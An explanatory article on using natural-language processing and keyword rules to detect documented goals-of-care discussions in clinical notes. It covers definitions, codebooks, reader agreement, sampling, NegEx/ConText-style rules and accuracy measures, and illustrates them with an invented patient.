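# Finding documented goals of care in clinical notes with natural-language processing

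## Goals of care and where they are recorded

Goals of care are the overall aims of a person's medical care, such as living longer, staying able to function, or being comfortable, based on what that person values. They matter most in serious illness, when a treatment that might prolong life may also be one the patient would rather not have. Clinicians learn these goals by talking with the patient or family and often record them as ordinary sentences in a clinical note. Natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, can help search those sentences when there are too many notes to read by hand.

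Patients' recorded wishes have little effect on care if nobody can find them. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Capturing Treatment Preferences for End-of-Life Care* (2015), people with serious illness or frailty often receive treatment that conflicts with their wishes. Some never discussed or recorded their preferences, while others have a record that staff cannot locate when they need it. Software can help only the second group.

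There is still fairly little research on the problem. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, found 121 studies that applied machine learning to the care of people with life-limiting illness. Only 16 dealt mainly with communication and language processing, while 51 predicted death or survival. Two thirds of the 121 studies had gone no further than testing a model on data from the setting where it was built, and 21 had reached prospective use or a clinical workflow.

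### One patient and several kinds of statement

Ruth, an invented patient, is 74 and has lung cancer that has spread to her bones. Two years ago she signed an advance directive, a legal document in which a person states treatment wishes or names a decision-maker. Ruth named her daughter. If Ruth loses the capacity to make her own decisions, her daughter will make them as her surrogate.

In March Ruth told her oncologist she wanted to be at home and would not want a breathing machine. The oncologist typed both remarks into that day's note. In April she came into hospital with pneumonia, and after talking with her the ward doctor entered a code status, the instruction on what to do if the heart or breathing stops. "Full code" means staff attempt everything. Ruth's code status was do-not-resuscitate (DNR) and do-not-intubate (DNI), so staff would neither try to restart her heart nor put a tube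 into her windpipe. Before she went home, she and the doctor also completed a POLST form, a portable medical order used in the United States that records choices about life-sustaining treatment. Discussing and recording such wishes before they are needed is called advance care planning.

Ruth's wish to be at home is a value, which guides decisions but doesn't settle them. She might well accept a few days in hospital for an infection that antibiotics can cure. Her objection to a breathing machine is a treatment preference. It concerns a particular intervention and may be conditional, since she might refuse the machine entirely or object only to more than a week on it. The DNI entry is an order, which staff must follow. A nurse who finds Ruth struggling to breathe at night follows the order because there is no time to work out what a remark about home implies for intubation. It is also unsafe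 to infer Ruth's other wishes from the order. DNR covers resuscitation and does not by itself rule out chemotherapy, antibiotics or intensive care.

The two documents in Ruth's file differ in the same way. An advance directive communicates preferences, "not medical orders", according to MSD Manual's *Differences Between Advance Directives and POLST*. Ruth could write hers at any adult age, while in good health, alone or with a lawyer. National POLST's *Who is a POLST form for?* explains that a POLST form turns a patient's wishes into a signed medical order that emergency personnel can follow more easily. A health professional completes it for someone who is already seriously ill or frail.

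An advance directive and a POLST form do not replace each other. Of the two, only the advance directive appoints a surrogate, according to *Advance Care Planning*, a comparison chart from the Montana Department of Labor and Industry. In most states a surrogate can complete, change or void the patient's POLST form, but not the directive. If a system reports only "planning document found", a doctor still needs to find out whether there is an order to follow or a surrogate to call.

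### Where the statements sit in the record

An electronic health record stores some information in structured fields, such as orders or form entries, and the rest as free text. Ruth's wishes could easily be recorded in five places.

| Place in the record | What it might hold for Ruth | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | DNR and DNI, with the doctor's name and the time of entry | Structured field |
| Scanned documents | The advance directive and the POLST form | Image, often without searchable text |
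| Planning module | Her daughter's telephone number, a short account of a conversation | Fixed fields, often with a box for free text |
| Progress notes | Her wish to be at home, her view of breathing machines | Free text |
| Palliative care consults | Her fears, the trade-offs she would accept, what her daughter understands | Free text, sometimes under template headings |

Structured entries are the easiest to retrieve, and in a cardiac arrest the current order is what matters. But an order doesn't include the reasons for it. If Ruth's daughter has to decide in June about an operation that no form mentions, the useful records are the oncologist's sentence from March and whatever a palliative care specialist (one who treats symptoms and distress in serious illness) wrote after an hour at the bedside. If a clinician never opens the planning module, any record of the conversation will also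 be in free text.

A randomized trial by Christopher Manz of Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and colleagues gives an idea of how often that happens. It was published in June 2026 in the *Journal of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network* as *Pathways to Advance Targeted and Helpful Serious Illness Conversations (PATH-SIC)*. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a serious illness conversation as covering prognosis, treatment goals and end-of-life preferences. This overlaps heavily with a goals-of-care discussion, though definitions of both vary between studies.

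The trial tested whether reminders, or "nudges", lead to more of these conversations. It enrolled 1,051 adults with cancer who were starting a treatment associated with a poor prognosis. The researchers assigned them to one of four arms: an email to the clinician before a visit, a letter and questionnaire to the patient, both, or neither. They then counted conversations over the next 60 days. The main count used the planning module alone. A second count, specified in advance, added conversations that NLP software found in the free text of clinicians' notes. The figures below come from The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care*.

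| Arm | Patients | Planning module alone | Module or free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 261 | 10.7% | 22.6% |
| Clinician nudge | 240 | 16.7% | 28.8% |
| Patient nudge | 273 | 10.6% | 22.3% |
| Both nudges | 277 | 17.3% | 32.5% |

(HealthDay (2026) gives the last two arm sizes the other way round, but only the sizes shown here reproduce the published percentages.)

The rates correspond to about 145 patients with a conversation recorded in the module and about 279 when free text is also counted. Nearly half of the patients with a documented conversation therefore had none in the module, which was designed for recording them. False alarms by the software would raise that estimate, and missed conversations would lower it. But the gap is 10 to 15 percentage points in every arm, so it would take a great many false alarms to account for it. *Pathways to Advance Targeted and Helpful Serious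 Illness Conversations*, a summary by the Center to Advance Palliative Care, also supports looking beyond structured fields.

The choice of count also changes how well the nudges seem to have worked. When only the module was counted, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with the combined nudge than with no nudge (p = .045). With free text included, the difference was 9.9 points (p = .01), although the relative increase fell from about 62 percent to about 44 percent. The "79% higher odds" in National Comprehensive Cancer Network's *Well-Timed Nudges Help Care Providers to Honor the Wishes of Patients* (2026) compares odds, which gives a larger figure than comparing the rates themselves. The fuller count also helps test whether the reminders only led clinicians to file in the module what they would otherwise have typed into a progress note. If so, the module rate would have risen, but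 the rate with free text included would have stayed the same.

Eligibility for the trial also depended on the planning module. The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Pathways to Advance Targeted and Helpful Serious Illness Conversations (PATH-SIC)*, excludes patients with a conversation recorded in the module in the previous six months, but not those whose conversations were recorded only in free text. If Ruth's oncologist had talked with her in March and written it up in a progress note, the oncologist could still have received an email in April suggesting that they have the conversation.

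### What the notes contain

Ernecoff, Wessell and colleagues (2021), in *How well do documented goals-of-care discussions for patients with stage IV cancer*, read charts by hand to find out what the documented discussions contained. They followed 492 patients with stage IV solid tumours whom one North Carolina hospital had admitted with an acute illness in 2017 and 2018, and read each chart from admission to 60 days afterwards. To count as a goals-of-care discussion, the text had to cover the patient's prognosis or understanding of the illness, and also goals or treatment options, so "DNR" alone would not qualify.

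By that standard, 206 patients (42 percent) had a documented discussion. Documentation was more common among those closest to death, but 46 of the 156 patients who died had none. A search tool could have helped those 46 only if their clinicians had written something that fell short of the definition.

Of the 206 sets of notes, 83 percent included the patient's goals or values, and 98 percent included at least one treatment preference. Hospice and cancer treatment each came up in 62 percent, resuscitation in 51 percent and intensive care in 38 percent. Prognosis was recorded much less consistently. Although 89 percent of the notes recorded that the cancer was advanced or incurable, only 22 percent mentioned life expectancy and 10 percent described what was likely to happen next. Only 5 percent included a discussion of who should decide for the patient, beyond a name and contact details.

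The 83 percent covers only notes that had already met a fairly demanding definition, and the share among all 492 patients is about 35 percent. *What are you afraid of?*, a study of serious illness communication with cancer patients on Canadian general medicine wards, found that clinicians documented code status far more readily than discussions of values. The two results are broadly consistent, because clinicians who write a full account usually include what the patient cares about, but often the only entry is the code status.

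Clinicians at the North Carolina hospital also had a planning template, the ACP Note. They recorded the discussion there for 84 of the 206 patients and elsewhere for the other 122. Code status appeared in 76 percent of the template notes and 34 percent of the others, and broad goals such as longevity or comfort appeared in 80 percent and 61 percent. Emotional and spiritual needs appeared less often in the template notes, at 7 percent compared with 22 percent. A tool that reads only the template would miss more than half of the patients, and it would find more about resuscitation and less about emotional and spiritual needs than the other notes contain.

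### Detecting, extracting, and knowing what the patient wants now

People who want software to "find goals of care" may mean any of three tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

Detection is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a note, or a patient's whole record, documents a discussion. That was enough for the nudge trial, which counted conversations, but the software detects documentation only as a proxy for the conversation. In *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, a later analysis of an earlier nudge trial with 17,696 patients, the researchers acknowledge that they used documentation because nobody had recorded the conversations. This measure misses good conversations that nobody wrote down and counts perfunctory ones as long as they were documented.

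Extraction identifies which treatment a passage concerns, whose opinion it records, and under what conditions that opinion applies. One clinician in the North Carolina study wrote "Patient wants to remain Full Code for now" and added that she might consider DNR as she neared the end of life. A detector should flag that passage, but an extractor that returned "DNR" would report the opposite of the patient's current position. Another note describes a man who does not want the patient to suffer and is "open to hospice at home if she survives to discharge". An extractor that reduced this to "patient wants hospice" would lose the condition and attribute the man's view to the patient.

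Establishing what the patient wants now is a different task, because the answer may not be in the record. Goals change over time, as that clinician acknowledged with "for now." Suppose Ruth decides in May that she would, after all, accept a breathing machine for a few days to get through a treatable infection, and tells only her daughter. In June, software could find the March note and quote it accurately, but the emergency doctor who relied on it would still be wrong about what Ruth wants. To find out, the doctor has to ask Ruth or, if she cannot answer, her surrogate, and the old note helps the doctor ask a better question.

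### The measures of accuracy

Published scores nearly always measure detection or extraction. Researchers calculate them by comparing the software's output with a reference standard, the labels that human readers gave the same text. Suppose Ruth's hospital tests a detector on 1,000 notes, and human readers have marked 100 of them as containing a goals-of-care discussion. The software flags 120 notes, including 80 of those 100.

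Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. The software wrongly flagged 40 of the 900 notes without a discussion, so its specificity is 860 of 900, or about 96 percent.

Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of the system's positive results that are correct. Here it is 80 of 120, or 67 percent, so a clinician who opens the flagged notes will find nothing relevant in one out of three. Precision can be this low even when specificity is 96 percent, because notes without a discussion far outnumber notes with one.

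The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

This detector's F1 is 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging every note or only the two or three most obvious ones.

Many systems give each note a score, and someone then chooses the threshold above which a note counts as positive. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive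 value against sensitivity. The area under it also has a maximum of 1.0, but random guessing gives roughly the share of true cases in the data, which is 0.10 in this example. An area of 0.60 would therefore be good for the precision-recall curve, though poor for the ROC curve.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance alone would produce. With *p*ₒ for the agreement observed and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

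κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two nurses each mark 20 of the same 100 notes as containing a goals-of-care discussion. They agree on 15 of those and on 75 notes without one, so they agree on 90 percent of the notes. But two people who each marked a random fifth of the notes would agree 68 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.69.

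Researchers usually report kappa for the human labels to check the reference standard. In the study by Ernecoff and colleagues, chart reviewers practised on 20 patients in batches of five, settled their differences after each batch, and reached a kappa of 1.0 on the last one. That score applies only to extracting data from the charts. To label what each discussion contained, two coders read every text together and agreed on the codes, so there are no independent judgements to compare.

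## Deciding what counts and labelling notes by hand

Before building anything, a team has to define its reference standard by deciding what counts as a goals-of-care discussion, whose notes to read, what period to cover, and whether to score passages, notes or patients. Each choice changes how many discussions there are to find.

The name a study gives its outcome doesn't reliably show what the researchers counted. *The Sowers of Seeds*, a study of hospital staff who help patients talk about their goals, notes that people sometimes treat advance care planning, goals-of-care conversations and palliative care consultations as synonyms, although the three meet different needs. Other researchers have counted what was easy to retrieve. According to *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients*, earlier studies used code status or POLST orders as a limited stand-in for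 goals.

### Two definitions

*Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot trial with 150 seriously ill patients at two University of Washington hospitals. Half the patients and their clinicians received a guide meant to prompt a conversation. The researchers counted discussions of the "overarching aims of medical care for a patient", but not code status on its own or a mention of an old planning document. They kept both exclusions in a later trial with 2,512 patients.

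The VIDEO-PCE trial used a broader definition. In *Video Intervention and Goals-of-Care Documentation in Hospitalized Older Adults*, Volandes, Zupanc and colleagues (2023) followed 10,802 patients aged 65 or over in two hospitals. Nurses and social workers there, trained as "palliative care educators", talked with patients and showed them short videos.

| Choice | Washington pilot trial | VIDEO-PCE trial |
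|---|---|---|
| What counts | Values, goals or treatment preferences; new planning documents; hospice or comfort care; referral to palliative care for a goals-of-care discussion | Any conversation about goals, a surrogate, limits on life-sustaining treatment, palliative care, hospice, or a time-limited trial (trying a treatment for an agreed period) |
| Code status alone | Excluded | Counts if it limits treatment |
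| Whose notes | Inpatient physicians, trainees and advanced practice practitioners | All notes in the record |
| Period | Randomization to discharge | The whole hospital stay |
| Unit reported | Patient | Patient |

*An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults*, a trial in cancer care, used almost the same list as VIDEO-PCE but left out time-limited trials. It called the result "advance care planning".

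Whose notes are counted affects how a result can be interpreted. In VIDEO-PCE, the share of patients with a documented discussion rose from 50.1 percent under usual care to 62.2 percent with the educators. But the educators wrote notes on 3,355 of the 6,023 patients in the intervention phase, and the count included all notes, so part of the rise may come from educators recording their own conversations. The Washington rule on authors would have excluded most of the educators' notes. The rise is a fair result if the aim is for somebody to have the conversation, but it is weaker evidence that doctors talked with patients more often.

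Five invented sentences from Ruth's April admission show how each definition applies to the same text. The Washington labels come from the March 2021 codebook, which Lee, Kross and Torrence (2023) published in *Supplementary Online Content*. The VIDEO-PCE labels follow that trial's published list.

| Sentence | Washington, 2021 | VIDEO-PCE |
|---|---|---|
| "Discussed CPR with Ruth. She chooses DNR/DNI." | No, code status only | Yes, limit on treatment |
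| "Ruth says being at home matters more to her than extra time." | Yes | Yes |
| "Ruth confirms her daughter should decide if she cannot." | No, separate code for decision-makers | Yes, surrogate |
| "Asked Ruth if she would like to meet the palliative care team." | No, too little content | Yes, palliative care |
| "Advance directive on file from two years ago." | No, nobody discussed it this time | No, no conversation |

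If each sentence were the only relevant line in a different patient's record, the rate would be 20 percent under one definition and 80 percent under the other. These sentences are deliberately borderline, so the gap in real records would be smaller. The choice of definition affects accuracy scores just as much. A detector that reproduced the VIDEO-PCE labels perfectly would have a positive predictive value of 25 percent against the Washington labels, and one that reproduced the Washington labels perfectly would have a sensitivity of 25 percent against the VIDEO-PCE labels.

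Similarly, the Washington researchers got different counts when they labelled the 4,642 real notes from their pilot trial twice. The first time, they found goals-of-care discussions in 109 notes, or 2 percent. The second time, for *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023), they used a revised codebook and found discussions in 340 notes, or 7 percent.

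Judging by the wording of the two codebooks, the new rules probably account for most of the increase, although a second reading under the old rules would also have given a somewhat different number. The pilot version, *Chart Abstractor Codebook for Project to Improve Communication in Serious Illness* (Lee, Okimoto and colleagues, 2020), reserved the main code for new discussions and had separate codes for summaries of earlier discussions and for copied text. Under the 2021 rules, a summary counts if the conversation took place during the same admission, so one family meeting can make a week of notes positive. The 2021 rules also count a line such as "Full code, although patient would not want prolonged artificial support" as a full discussion, whereas the pilot version classed it as "cursory". Another change went in the opposite direction. The pilot version used a sentence about a patient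 who chose DNR/DNI after discussing resuscitation as an example of a treatment preference within a goals-of-care discussion, but the 2021 version uses it as an example of code status alone.

In the Washington pilot, 8 percent of usual-care patients had a documented discussion, compared with 50.1 percent in VIDEO-PCE. The studies differed in more than their definitions of a discussion. The pilot excluded patients who already had a discussion on record in that stay, and it started counting at randomization, a median of four days after admission. Its patients were also younger, with a mean age of 59 against 78. The two published rates therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the definition, or whether Seattle's doctors talk less.

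### From a codebook to a label

A codebook turns a definition into instructions that different readers can apply the same way. The Washington team met weekly for four months to write theirs, and revised it the next year because readers had trouble labelling notes consistently without the rest of the chart. In simplified form, a reader using the 2021 version asks four questions about a passage.

1. Does it touch on any value, goal, treatment preference or prognosis?
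2. Did someone discuss this with the patient or surrogate, or at least check it with them, during the current admission or visit?
3. Does it contain anything beyond code status?
4. Does it concern the overall goals of care, as opposed to a routine decision such as whether to biopsy a nodule?

A passage counts as a goals-of-care discussion if the answer to all four questions is yes. A passage that fails gets a label for the reason, such as "living in the past" for an old conversation that nobody has revisited. Other labels cover plans not yet carried out ("GOC pending family meeting, likely in AM") and statements that no discussion took place. Adding these labels takes time, but if a hospital later decides that code status conversations should count, it can add that category back without rereading thousands of notes.

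The codebook also needs rules for checklists, imported text and repeated accounts. Washington's readers labelled only the ticked items in a checklist, and treated an automatically imported list of planning documents as having no content. When a senior doctor's attestation repeated the trainee's account of a conversation, they labelled both. The number of positive passages can therefore exceed the number of conversations.

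Readers marked passages ranging from a clause to several paragraphs. The researchers then used a program to cut the notes into pieces, with a median length of nine words, and labelled a piece positive if it overlapped a marked passage. A note was positive if any of its pieces was, and a patient was positive if any of their notes was. This is a sensible way to label pieces, notes and patients from one round of reading, but some positive pieces will mean little by themselves, and a single wrong label can make a patient positive.

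In the pilot trial, the readers, or abstractors, did not know which patients had received the guide or when each patient had enrolled. Blinding was harder in VIDEO-PCE. Lakin, Zupanc and colleagues (2022), in *Study protocol for Video Images about Decisions to Improve Ethical Outcomes*, acknowledged that it could not be perfect because a person had to read the text. They planned to label notes in large batches and, where they could, to use staff who had not dealt with the patient. An educator's note would still have revealed the intervention. Outside a trial there are no groups to hide, but readers making a reference standard shouldn't see the software's answer before giving their own.

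### How far the readers agree

Double abstraction means that a second person labels some of the notes without seeing the first person's labels. In the pilot trial, Lee and colleagues did this for a random 357 of the 4,642 notes, and the two readings agreed on 93 percent of them. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if positive notes were common. At the overall rate of 2 percent, the sample would contain about eight positive notes, and the readers disagreed on whether about 25 were positive.

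The published figures aren't enough to calculate kappa exactly, but it would be about 0.35 if both readers marked the same eight of the 33 notes that either marked, and the other 25 were split evenly between them. A reader who marked nothing would have agreed with the final labels on about 98 percent of the notes. For a rare finding, a team should publish the full two-by-two table of the readers' labels, because overall agreement mostly reflects the notes that clearly lack it.

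Disagreements have two main causes. Sometimes one reader has missed a sentence deep in a long note, and the pair can settle it in seconds. Sometimes both have read the sentence but understood it differently, which usually means the codebook needs another rule. Ernecoff and colleagues logged such decisions in an operational guide, and kept discussing uncertain cases after the readers had begun working alone, to stop their standards drifting. Under the Washington codebook, a reader who is unsure still picks the best label, then adds a "flag for review" code and writes down the question. For the relabelling, five abstractors settled disagreements by consensus. A team that does this should save the original labels, since it cannot calculate agreement from the consensus labels. When a rule changes, someone also has to recheck the notes labelled under the old one.

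### Sampling when positive passages are rare

On the second reading, 23 percent of the Washington patients had a documented discussion and 7 percent of the notes contained one, but only 446 of 201,394 pieces of text (0.2 percent) were positive. At those rates, a team sampling at random would have to read about 45,000 pieces of text to find 100 positive pieces, or nearly 1,400 whole notes to find 100 positive notes.

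The 340 positive notes also came from only 34 patients, an average of ten each. Notes about the same patient repeat the same facts and often the same sentences, so the set has much less variety than notes from 340 different patients would have. For a test set, it makes sense to sample patients and read everything written about them in the period, as Lee and colleagues did for 159 people in the larger trial. This is also the most direct way to learn how many patients a system misses altogether.

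Enriched sampling means deliberately including more of some kind of record than a random sample would contain. It saves a lot of reading, but the proportions in the sample no longer match those in the hospital. The detector in the earlier example had a positive predictive value of 67 percent when 10 percent of the notes were positive. The same detector's positive predictive value would be 95 percent in an enriched set where half the notes are positive, and 58 percent in a hospital where 7 percent are positive.

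A team can correct for this if it knows how it drew the sample. In the larger Washington trial, the researchers wanted enough patients with dementia to study them separately, so these patients made up half of the 159 sampled but only 11 percent of the trial. Before calculating accuracy, the researchers resampled the data to match the trial's proportion of patients with dementia. This raised the estimated share of positive notes only from 11 to 12 percent, because discussions were not much rarer among patients with dementia.

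Enriching by keyword carries a worse risk. Kross (2023), a member of the Washington team, reported in a talk that searching for the phrase "goals of care" found only 38.3 percent of the notes with a discussion. If readers label only notes that contain the phrase, the other 62 percent never enter the reference standard, and a system could miss all of them and still score perfectly.

Estimating a keyword's sensitivity requires reading some of the notes without the keyword as well. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, of which 1,000 contain the keyword. Readers label 500 of those and find 300 goals-of-care discussions, which implies 600 in all. They also label 500 of the remaining 9,000 and find five, which implies another 90. The keyword's estimated sensitivity is then 600 out of 690, or 87 percent. Because the estimate of 90 is based on only five discussions, the true number could plausibly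 be anywhere from 30 to 210, which puts the sensitivity between about 74 and 95 percent. Narrowing that range requires reading more notes without the keyword, very few of which will contain a discussion.

### Scoring software against people who disagree

When software and a human label differ, either may be wrong. Scoring a second reader as if they were the software gives a useful comparison. In the kappa example above, one reader scored against the other would get an F1 of about 0.39. If software scored 0.70 against that same reader, it would match that reader's habits better than the second reader did, but its labels would not necessarily be correct. Consensus labels are a better target because they remove many individual slips, though they still reflect the group's shared assumptions.

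Teams often recheck the cases where the software and the labels disagree, and find that some labels were wrong. Correcting only those labels can raise the software's score but not lower it, because nobody has looked for cases where the two agree and both are wrong. A fair review also includes a random sample of the agreements.

Even perfect labels would describe only the notes, which are a proxy for the conversations. In the pilot trial, Lee and colleagues also asked patients or surrogates whether a goals-of-care discussion had taken place. Their answers matched the record 54 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.10, hardly better than chance. The record was not necessarily wrong where the two disagreed, because 20 of 57 respondents who had reported a discussion at enrolment said a few days later that there had been none since admission.

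Some passages are unclear however carefully people read them. If the task is to detect whether a discussion took place, a default rule usually works better than a third label. Under the Washington flowchart, for instance, readers can treat a bare mention of a planning document as not current if nothing indicates when anyone discussed it. A third label is more useful when the task is to extract the goal itself. If a note records that Ruth "wants everything done as long as there is hope", a reader forced to choose between "prolong life" and "comfort" would be making up a preference for her. *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* had an "unclear" category for goals that were conditional, conflicting or thinly documented, and the study's readers reached a kappa of 0.67 with that option available.

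Readers should label a note "unclear" only when its text is ambiguous. A reader who doesn't understand a rule should flag the note for review instead. Flags should become rarer with practice, but ambiguous notes will keep arriving. The team also has to decide before testing how to score unclear notes. Excluding them makes any system look better because they are the hardest cases, and the system will still have to process them in use.

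### Codebooks to start from

The 2021 Washington codebook is probably the best place to begin for detecting discussions in hospital notes. It has the full flowchart, and most of its codes come with example sentences and near-misses. The 2020 version suits a team that wants to count only new conversations, or to separate copied text from fresh text. It includes a request to contact the lead author for permission before reusing it. The VIDEO-PCE list is shorter and suits a service that only wants to know whether anyone has raised these subjects, but a team would need to write its own rules for borderline sentences.

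A team more interested in how complete a conversation was could use the adapted codebook in *Content of Serious Illness Care conversation documentation*. It covers values or goals, understanding of the illness, end-of-life planning and preferences about life-sustaining treatment. Readers give one point for each element present, up to 17. The researchers applied the codebook to a dedicated form that physicians filled in after the conversation, so a team using it on ordinary progress notes should first test it on a few dozen of its own.

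## Searching with keywords and rules

The simplest way to apply a codebook by computer is to search notes for a list of words clinicians use when they write about the subjects it covers. Further rules then discard matches that mean something else. A rule-based system doesn't learn from labelled notes, so a team can start without any, but the team still needs some to find out what the system misses.

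### From a term list to a rule

Keeping a separate list for each domain (goals, code status, palliative care, hospice and surrogates) shows what a matched passage is about and lets the team fix a list that produces too many false matches without changing the others. Clinicians can propose the first terms, and reading real notes turns up the abbreviations and misspellings they missed. *Associations Between Family Member Involvement and Outcomes of Patients*, a study of intensive care notes, used a list that included likely typing errors.

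Each term becomes a regular expression, a pattern that matches a set of similar strings. The pattern `goals? (of|for) care` matches "goal of care", "goals of care" and "goals for care", because the question mark makes the letter before it optional and the vertical bar means "or". In `\bDNR\b`, each `\b` stands for the edge of a word, so the pattern doesn't match those three letters inside a longer word.

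Someone then has to read the patterns' matches to find false positives, although this won't reveal the passages the patterns missed. For *Detecting Problematic Opioid Use in the Electronic Health Record*, three researchers drafted candidate patterns, and two others read 50 to 100 matches for each. The team then tested whether it helped to require a related word nearby or to discard negated matches.

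Section and template filters remove text that would cause false matches. A program can recognise a heading such as "Family history" and skip everything up to the next heading. It can also delete standard sentences that a template inserts into every note, or a "Code status:" line that nobody filled in. Excluding any section risks missing a documented goal, since a doctor may type a patient's wish to stay at home under "Social history".

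The usual rules for negation, history and family members come from two programs that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh wrote to find diseases. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes NegEx, which checks whether a disease or finding is described as absent. It looks for a phrase such as "no" or "without" and marks as absent any disease term that follows with at most five words in between. Some phrases apply instead to terms that come before them. NegEx ignores a separate list of "pseudo-negations", phrases such as "not ruled out" that only look negative.

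In a test on 1,000 sentences, NegEx found 77.8 percent of the absent conditions, and 84.5 percent of the conditions it marked as absent really were. An older program that negated everything up to the end of the sentence found 88.3 percent of the absent conditions, but only 68.4 percent of those it marked as absent really were. Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82 percent of NegEx's correct negations. Negations based on the word "not" were correct only 58 percent of the time.

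*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to conditions that are historical, hypothetical or somebody else's. Each category has its own trigger words, such as "history", "if" or "mother's". A trigger normally applies to the rest of the sentence, but a termination term can stop it sooner. If a sentence mentions a mother's heart failure and then the patient's chest pain, the word "patient" stops "mother's" from applying to the chest pain.

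On 90 emergency department reports, ConText found 97 percent of the negated conditions, 67 percent of the historical ones, and four of the eight that belonged to someone other than the patient. These figures may be slightly high because the physician who made the reference labels revised them after seeing where they differed from the output of the larger system that included ConText.

These rules need changing before anyone uses them to find goals of care. Discarding negated terms works for "no fever" in a search for diseases, but here it would lose treatment preferences such as "does not want intubation". A rule that filters out statements about relatives correctly excludes a mother's heart failure, but it could also discard a daughter's account of what the patient would want. ConText also treats "if" as a sign that a condition is hypothetical, even though many real preferences are conditional.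 For this task, the rules should exclude statements that no conversation took place and statements about a relative's own care.

### Six sentences by hand

This small rule set looks for conversations that would count under the broad VIDEO-PCE definition. It ignores capital letters.

1. Remove any text under the heading "Family history", and any heading with nothing after it.
2. Find every match for these patterns:
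   - Goals: `goals? (of|for) care`
   - Code status: `\bDN(R|I)\b|full code|intubat`
   - Palliative care: `palliative`
   - Hospice: `hospice`
   - Surrogate: `surrogate|health ?care proxy`
3. Cancel a match if "not discussed", "no discussion" or "deferred" occurs within five words of it.
4. Cancel a match if "mother", "father", "sister" or "brother" occurs in the five words before it.
5. Flag the sentence if any match is left.

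Rule 4 leaves out spouses and children because they often speak for the patient. The following sentences all come from the main text of Ruth's notes, so rule 1 removes none of them.

| Sentence | What the rules do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed goals of care with Ruth, who hopes to stay at home." | The goals pattern matches and nothing cancels it | Correctly flagged |
| "Ruth told me she does not want intubation." | The code status pattern matches, and "does not want" is no reason to cancel | Correctly flagged |
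| "Goals of care not discussed today as Ruth was drowsy." | The goals pattern matches, but rule 3 cancels it | Correctly left out |
| "Ruth has finished palliative radiotherapy to her hip." | "Palliative" matches, although it describes a treatment for pain | False positive |
| "Her sister, who had the same cancer, spent her last month in hospice." | "Hospice" matches, and "sister" is too far away for rule 4 | False positive |
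| "Ruth would take a few good weeks in her garden over months of treatment." | No pattern matches | Missed |

The rules find two of the three conversations, and two of their four flags are correct. A team could remove both false positives, but each fix could also miss relevant sentences. Searching for "palliative care" instead of "palliative" would exclude the radiotherapy, but it would also miss "Ruth agrees to see palliative tomorrow". Extending rule 4 to the whole sentence would remove the false positive about the sister, but it would also cancel the flag on "Her sister drove her in today, and Ruth asked about hospice", unless the team added a ConText-style rule that the patient's name ends the part about the sister.

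The missed sentence is harder to fix. Adding "garden" to the goals list would catch it, but the list could still miss what matters to the next patient, such as a grandchild's wedding.

### Software that highlights and people who decide

ClinicalRegex, a standalone desktop program from a research group at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, is a tool for screened human review and leaves most of these judgements to a person. The user loads a file of notes and a keyword library, and the program highlights the matches. A trained reader then looks at each match in context and decides whether it counts.

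Lindvall Lab, which develops ClinicalRegex, says its keyword lists err on the side of matching too much, because readers review every match but never see what the search missed. A reader would dismiss the matches about Ruth's radiotherapy and her sister's hospice stay in seconds, but wouldn't see the sentence about the garden, because the search didn't match it.

The keyword lists have grown a good deal. Lindvall Lab's *Publications and Keyword Libraries* gives the number of terms for each study, including an early study on palliative surgery, a validation study in three health systems, and VIDEO-PCE.

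| Domain | Palliative surgery, 2018 | Three health systems, 2021 | VIDEO-PCE, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of care | 2 | 26 | 94 |
| Code status or limits on treatment | 3 | 32 | 31 |
| Palliative care | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Hospice | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Surrogate | none | none | 20 |
| Time-limited trials | none | none | 4 |
| Resuscitation, tube feeding and dialysis | none | none | 60 |
| Total | 8 | 65 | 222 |

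(VIDEO-PCE also had a second, slightly shorter list with 216 terms.)

A conversation about hospice nearly always includes the word "hospice", so searching for that one term found many of them. No single word is as reliable for conversations about goals of care, and the list of search terms for those grew from two to 94.

The three-system study is the main validation of the method. Charlotta Lindvall and her colleagues searched 79,797 notes on 435 patients with advanced cancer from oncology clinics at Duke Health, Mayo Clinic and Northwell Health, dated March 2018 to March 2019. They looked for four kinds of documentation: conversations about goals of care, limits on life-sustaining treatment, involvement of palliative care, and discussion of hospice. Measured against manual chart review, F1 in the validation data ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across the four. Review with the software took one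 to five minutes per patient, compared with 30 to 120 minutes for manual review. For all 435 patients, that would be 7 to 36 hours with the software and 218 to 870 hours manually.

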